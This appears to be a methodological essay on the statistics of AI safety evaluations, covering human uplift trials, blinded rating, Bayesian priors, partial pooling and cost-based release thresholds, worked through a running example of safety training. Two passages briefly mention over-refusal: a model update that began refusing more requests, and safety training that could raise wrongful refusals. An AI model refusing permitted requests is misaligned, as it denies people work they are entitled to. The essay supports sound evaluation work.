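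The raters agreed only moderately on whether a response was proper. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 on 74 conversations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement among raters who don't know the conditions mostly adds noise, so it is unlikely to have created the gain, but a different panel would give a different share of "proper" responses. The researchers didn't check whether raters had come to recognise the layer's style.

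The layer's measured accuracy at detecting danger to others depends heavily on how many psychologists must agree that a conversation is risky. In the main analysis, one psychologist's concern was enough, and 84% of the layer's detections of harm to others were correct. When a majority had to agree, the figure fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm barely changed. The researchers argue that missing a real threat is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable, but false alarms also have downsides, which the study didn't fully measure. The layer wrongly detected risk in about 15% of safe conversations, and nobody rated the chatbot's responses in those.

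The simulated patients are a bigger limitation than the statistics. The model playing them was instructed to share information from their backstory, whereas a person in crisis may hint, hold back or change the subject. GPT-5-chat also wrote the backstories, checked the layer's flags and was one of the chatbots, which may have made the risks easier for the layer to recognise. Both versions of each conversation used the same simulated patient, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the gain could be much smaller with real patients.

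Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, and the tenth received a fee from it. Using outside raters and hiding the conditions from them made it hard for the company to influence individual ratings. But it still had influence over what counted as a good response, because three of the people who built the layer also helped develop the rating scheme. The layer instructs the chatbot to offer suitable crisis resources and stay with the safety issue, and the scheme rewards both. Psychologists might well have wanted these criteria anyway, but a rubric from an independent group would have been a harder test.

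The study also had no sham layer, such as a one-line reminder, inserted at the same moment, that the user might be at risk. Such a reminder could have produced part of the gain. Outsiders can re-rate the published conversations, but they can't easily run the layer on new patients because the code isn't public. A replication with access to the layer, an independent rubric and a sham reminder would resolve most of these doubts without putting a real patient at risk.

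### Trials with people

Some safety claims are about what people can do with a model, such as a developer's claim that its safeguards stop novices from getting useful help with a dangerous task. To test this, researchers can randomly assign people to use the model with safeguards, the model without them, or no AI, and compare how well they do on a safe substitute for the task. Studies that compare people with and without AI in this way are called *human uplift studies*.

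*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, reports interviews with 16 experts who had run such studies. The median study had 110 participants, or 55 per arm if split evenly into two arms. This is slightly fewer than the 62 per arm needed to detect a rise in success from 10% to 30%. Kelly and colleagues recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would require about 70% more participants.

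The model can change during the study. One expert described a model that began refusing more requests, under the same name, after the team had designed its experiment around the earlier behaviour. If an update affects all participants equally, the comparison between arms is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If a larger share of one arm finishes after the update, the update can create a false effect. The best remedy is for the provider to guarantee a fixed version until the study ends, though the risk is also lower in short studies.

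Participants can also undermine the comparison by sharing methods or using AI when they shouldn't. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone in a no-AI group can open a chatbot at home. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rises to 15%, the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15, and the study needs about 120 people per arm instead of 62. This error is dangerous in a safety study because it makes the AI look less helpful to an attacker than it is.

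Experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart, and offering amnesty after the study to those who admit breaking the rules. Rewards for good performance make the task more realistic but also make cheating more tempting.

Recruitment is harder to fix because researchers can't recruit the terrorists or criminals whose behaviour they want to predict. Instead, they use students or professionals with different skills and motives. Researchers in ordinary fields make similar compromises because of cost. One expert studied law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Experience with AI also matters, since a novice who gets little help from a model today might get much more after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this experience beforehand and balance it between the arms, but they can't measure how skilled future users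 will be.

These studies take months and quickly become dated, because testing the next model means recruiting new people. They make most sense for a few severe risks where a model's answers alone are a poor guide to harm. A staged release is a cheaper way to test a new safeguard, provided that the company randomly chooses who gets it first.

### Methods ranked by cost

The table lists the methods from cheapest to most expensive for a test like the developer's. The last column rates the error each method removes as large, moderate or small. The order and the ratings are rough judgements, and could change if the test were of a different claim.

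| Method | Extra cost | Error it removes | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power calculation | Minutes | Tests too small to find a real effect, and exaggerated results when they do | Large |
| Fixed stopping rule | A line in the plan | False positives from repeated looks | Moderate; large with many looks |
| Random assignment and order | Under an hour | Differences in attackers' skill, raters' strictness or timing | Small for shared prompts; large for human attackers |
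| Blinded raters | A few hours | Marks that follow the rater's expectations | Large if many answers are borderline |
| Written plan | About a day | Choosing the best-looking analysis or result | Large |
| Matched copies | Up to twice as many answers | Differences between prompts or conversations | Moderate |
| Positive control | One more test, on a model known to be unsafe | Clean results caused by weak attacks or faulty scoring | Large when there are few or no failures |
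| Sham control | One more training run per seed | Effects of further training in general | Large for claims about the method; irrelevant to a release decision |
| Replication by another team | Weeks, plus access to both models | Bugs, conflicts of interest and quirks of one test | Large |
| Trial with people | Months and often 100 or more participants | The gap between a model's answers and what people can do with them | Large for claims about real-world harm |

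## Combining weak results into a decision

Few tests use every method in that table, so readers usually have to act on results that are small, flawed or both. Their decision should also depend on what people knew about similar interventions before the test and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

### Adding prior knowledge to a small test

A Bayesian analysis combines a test result with a prior to produce a distribution that describes how plausible each possible effect is after the test. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls this the *posterior distribution*.

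The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is zero when an intervention does nothing. In the running example, the estimate is −1.35, with a standard error of 0.63. Suppose a sceptic's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the old model's rate is 30%, this sceptic is 95% sure, before seeing the data, that the new model's rate after the training is between 14% and 53%.

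The posterior estimate is an average of the test result and the centre of the prior, each weighted by its precision (1 divided by the variance). The test has a precision of 1/0.63², or about 2.5, and the prior has a precision of 1/0.5², or 4. The test therefore gets 39% of the weight, and the estimate moves from −1.35 to −0.52. The odds ratio moves from 0.26 to about 0.59, with a 95% range from 0.28 to 1.28. With a wider prior, whose standard deviation is 1, the test gets 72% of the weight and the odds ratio is about 0.38 (0.13 to 1.08).

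This pull towards the prior is called *shrinkage*, and it matters most for small tests. With 4,000 prompts per arm and the same two rates, even the sceptic's prior would leave the odds ratio at about 0.26 or 0.27.

Priors can be criticised as arbitrary, because the same 80 answers gave odds ratios of 0.59 and 0.38 under different priors, and a developer could choose whichever prior it liked. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) reply in *HiBayES* that an analyst has to state the prior openly, so others can criticise it. Readers can also ask for results under several priors and see which conclusions still hold.

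Van Zwet and Gelman (2020) argue in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* that leaving out the prior still amounts to assuming one. Anyone who reads an ordinary confidence interval as the range that probably contains the true effect is implicitly using a flat prior, which treats huge effects as being as plausible as small ones, an odd assumption in most fields.

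Van Zwet and Gelman propose estimating the prior from past studies. They remove random error from the spread of past results, as in the Cochrane analysis described earlier, to get the distribution of true effects, measured in standard errors. This distribution becomes the prior for the next study.

They tried this on 86 replications of psychology experiments and 178 late-stage (phase 3) drug trials with placebos. For a result just significant at the 5% level, the psychology prior divides the estimate by 1.7 and the drug-trial prior by only 1.15. The table applies both priors to the developer's result, along with a prior from the 23,747 Cochrane trials mentioned earlier. It assumes that the 80 answers are independent, that the rater marked them correctly and that the old model's true rate is 30%.

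| Prior | Odds ratio | Chance that the training helps at all | Chance of a fall of at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.26 | 98% | 90% |
| 178 phase 3 drug trials | 0.31 | 98% | 86% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 0.38 | 97% | 79% |
| 23,747 Cochrane trials | 0.42 | 95% | 69% |
| 86 psychology replications | 0.43 | 93% | 63% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.59 | 91% | 48% |

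The choice of prior hardly affects the conclusion that the training probably helps, but it greatly affects the estimated probability that the training helps by a useful amount. A decision often depends on this second probability, shown in the last column. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes success criteria that require a high probability that the effect exceeds a worthwhile minimum.

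None of these priors comes from safety research, which seems to lack a suitable collection of past studies. For fields without one, van Zwet and Gelman suggest a default prior that roughly halves estimates less than two standard errors from zero and barely changes very precise ones.

Because the method measures the prior in standard errors, the prior gets narrower as the sample grows. As a result, analysing 100 people and then updating with 300 more gives a different answer from analysing all 400 at once. A developer who might add prompts later should therefore decide beforehand which calculation to use.

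More fundamentally, the developer's test may not resemble the past studies at all. Van Zwet and colleagues expect some Bayesians and some frequentists to object to treating a new trial as interchangeable with thousands of others. They suggest that the resulting probability of success can still serve as a lower bound for someone with specific reasons for optimism, or as an upper bound for someone with reasons for pessimism.

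Under the FDA's draft guidance, past results must also be relevant to be borrowed. In two applications to treat children with type 2 diabetes, its reviewers accepted supporting analyses that borrowed data from adults. The disease progresses differently in children, but its biology is similar. A developer could borrow results from the same safety training on an earlier model if it had a comparable argument that the two models respond alike. The argument would be weaker if attackers had found new methods since.

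### Letting several small tests inform one another

A developer with several small tests can estimate the prior from those tests by fitting a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that the true effects differ between tests but come from a common distribution. The model estimates that distribution and the individual effects together.

Suppose the developer tests both models on 40 new prompts in each of five harm categories, and the attack success rates fall by 35, 20, 12.5, 7.5 and 0 points. Each of these results has a standard error of about 9 points. A simple version of the calculation has three steps:

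1. Average the five results, which gives 15 points.
2. Compare their variance with what chance would produce. The variance is about 178, and chance alone would give about 9², or 81. The remaining 97 is the estimated variance of the true effects.
3. Give each category's own result a weight of 97/178, or 55%, and give the rest to the average. The estimates become about 26, 18, 14, 11 and 7 points.

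This is called *partial pooling*. It lowers the best estimate and raises the worst, since luck probably contributed to both. If the variance had been 81 or less, the estimate for every category would have been 15 points.

HiBayES, software from the UK AI Security Institute, fits more elaborate models of this kind. The institute's *HiBayES* web page explains that evaluators often have little data because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Luettgau and colleagues say the method gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

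One analysis used GAIA, a 165-task test for AI agents. Four AI models attempted each task about ten times at each setting, and on most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the data better than a simpler model that didn't. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level but didn't clearly help o1 on hard tasks.

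That supports the choice of model, but it is weak evidence about very small tests. The ten attempts per task were part of a dataset of 11,650 attempts, so the model could draw on many other results. Luettgau and colleagues also didn't compare their estimates with known true values. A developer with 40 prompts in total can use the same software, but the results will depend much more on the priors.

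Treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's is risky for small tests. Suppose one model gives 2 harmful answers in 10 and another gives 120 in 400. The first interval runs from about 5% to 50% and the second from about 26% to 35%, so the models would count as equally safe under this rule. But the first model's rate could easily be half or one and a half times the second's. A claim of equivalence needs a margin set in advance, as in a non-inferiority test.

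Partial pooling can also mislead when one test differs from the others for a known reason. If the category with no improvement contains requests in Hindi, and the safety training used only English, the true benefit there may well be zero. The hierarchical model would still estimate that the training produced a 7-point fall in that category. The developer could prevent this by modelling the languages separately, but a single Hindi category would then have no others to pool with.

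*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medical statistics, where one family of models tended to do less well when a single patient characteristic drove large differences in a treatment's effect. It still recommends using shrinkage routinely, because the estimates are usually more realistic than either the raw subgroup results or a single average for everyone, and showing the shrunken and raw estimates together. Showing both is especially sensible for a severe harm, because averaging it with milder harms could hide a failure.

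With only a few tests, the amount of pooling is uncertain. In the example, the 95% range for the weight on a category's own result runs from zero to about 94%. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about pooling small numbers of medical studies, and distinguishes the average effect from the effect to expect in a new setting. For the five categories, the average fall is 15 points, with an interval from −2 to 32. The *prediction interval*, which estimates the range of true falls in similar categories, runs from −17 to 47. Reporting only the first interval would make the training look much more consistent than the data can show.

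### Why pooling can't remove a shared bias

Pooling tests that share a bias can make a false result look convincing. Suppose safety training does nothing, but the same hopeful rater scores ten tests of it and adds 10 points to the apparent benefit each time. If each test has a standard error of 9 points, a single test would typically have a p-value of about 0.27. Pooling all ten gives an apparent benefit of 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 16 and a p-value below 0.001.

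The reason is visible in the variance of the pooled estimate. For *k* tests of equal size, it is

σ² + (τ² + *s*²)/*k*

*s* is the standard error of each test, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and σ is the analyst's uncertainty about a bias common to all the tests. Adding tests shrinks only the second term. An analyst who ignores the bias sets σ to zero and gets an interval that is too narrow and centered on the wrong value.

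A hierarchical model can't detect a bias by comparing test results if the bias shifts them all by the same amount. If anything, the agreement between the results will look reassuring. Cochrane warned in an older version of its handbook that pooling invalid studies can yield "a narrow confidence interval around the wrong intervention effect estimate".

Using ten different raters would help only if their overestimates balanced their underestimates. Deeks and colleagues say that an average of biased results is correct only if the biases are symmetrical, which is unlikely. Ten developers who each hope their own safety training works will probably err in the same direction. A model that allows effects to vary between tests can increase the bias, because it gives relatively more weight to small tests, whose results are often inflated.

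One test without the flaw is stronger evidence here than many tests that share it. If blinded raters scored 400 prompts per arm and found no difference, the interval would extend about 5 or 6 points either side of zero. That result should outweigh the ten pooled tests, even though their interval is about as narrow.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Significance thresholds such as 0.05 take no account of what happens after a mistake. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs instead. Let *P* be the probability, after the test, that a model is unsafe. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *P* times the cost of a false assurance, meaning the release of an unsafe model that people believed to be safe. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) times the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release is the cheaper choice when

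*P*/(1 − *P*) ≤ cost of delay / cost of false assurance

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe, which equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. If *L* is the cost of a false assurance divided by the cost of delay, the test must therefore produce

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × prior odds)

In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and thinks a false assurance would be 100 times as bad as a delay, so the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or lower to justify giving the assurance. In the earlier table, that hundredfold shift took 915 clean prompts if the worrying harm rate was 1% and 92,097 if it was 0.01%.

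The number of clean prompts needed depends far more on how rare the harm is than on the prior odds or how bad each outcome would be. Suppose the harm rate is 1% and a regulator considers a false assurance 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts when starting from even odds that the model is unsafe, or 639 when starting from odds of one to four. With even odds, considering a false assurance 1,000 times as bad raises the number only by half, to 1,372, because each clean prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor. People who disagree about how much worse a false assurance is than a delay may therefore still agree on whether a test was large enough.

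The formula allows for only two choices, release or delay, but there is often a less drastic option. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case in which a company first decides only whether to keep investing in safety controls and gathering evidence. The company can reverse that decision, and it leaves whether to deploy for a later review.

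The running example shows how the same evidence can be enough for one decision and too little for another. Suppose the company will offer this chat model anyway and only has to choose between the old and new versions. If training that backfires would do about as much harm as successful training does good, the company should choose the new version whenever the training is more likely to help than to hurt. The probability that it helps is above 90% under every prior in the table of priors.

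Suppose the company wants to release a more capable and riskier model. It considers the release acceptable only if the same training lowers that model's attack success rate by at least 10 points, and it thinks a false assurance would be 20 times as bad as a delay. It then needs the probability of such a drop to be at least 20/21, or about 95%. The highest figure in the table is 90% and the sceptic's is 48%, even before allowing for the developer having tested a different model. The company should use the training on the riskier model too, but it shouldn't treat the training as sufficient reason to release that model.

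The case for adding the training assumes that it is cheap and harmless, which also needs evidence. The developer's 60 harmless requests per model were too few to rule out a large rise in wrongful refusals. The training could also do indirect harm if the company relaxed its monitoring or removed a filter because it believed the model was safe.

### Appraising the running example

An appraiser starts with the headline result and the claim it is meant to support. Here, the result is a fall from 12 harmful answers to 4, and the claim is that this safety training makes this chat model less likely to give harmful answers to this kind of prompt.

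The appraiser then asks where the prompts came from. If the developer built them from 8 templates, as in the earlier example, the interval for the 20-point fall includes zero.

The claim is about the training rather than one finished model, so having only one training run also adds uncertainty. If scores vary by 4 points between seeds, as assumed earlier, this widens the interval only slightly.

Because the rater was unblinded, the appraiser adjusts the estimate itself. If each arm had 10 borderline answers and the rater leaned as in the earlier example, 10 of the 20 points are bias. That figure is a guess, so the appraiser gives it a standard deviation of 5 points. Finally, the appraiser applies a prior centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 10 points, close to the sceptic's prior.

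| After allowing for | Estimated fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 80 independent answers | 20 points | 2 to 37 |
| Shared templates | 20 points | −5 to 45 |
| A single training run | 20 points | −6 to 46 |
| An unblinded rater | 10 points | −18 to 38 |
| A sceptical prior | 3 points | −13 to 19 |

The training still has about a 65% chance of helping, but only about a 21% chance of achieving a 10-point fall. These figures depend heavily on the guess about the rater's bias. If the bias was only 1 point, as the medical comparisons within trials suggest, the chances rise to about 80% and 34%. In either case, the appraiser would use the training if it proved harmless, but would not rely on it to justify releasing a riskier model.

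Without running a new experiment, the developer can report how many other tests it ran and publish the paired counts, which might narrow the interval. The easiest new experiment is to have two blinded raters mark the same 80 answers again, which takes each rater about an afternoon and needs no new answers or training runs.

If the blinded raters find about 8 harmful answers from each model, the apparent benefit came from the first rater, and the developer doesn't need a larger test. If they find 12 and 4 again, the estimate returns to 20 points but the interval stays wide. The developer should then write about 300 new prompts that don't share templates and send them to both models, which would give it a good chance of detecting even a 10-point fall. It should hold off on more training runs until that test shows a benefit worth reproducing.
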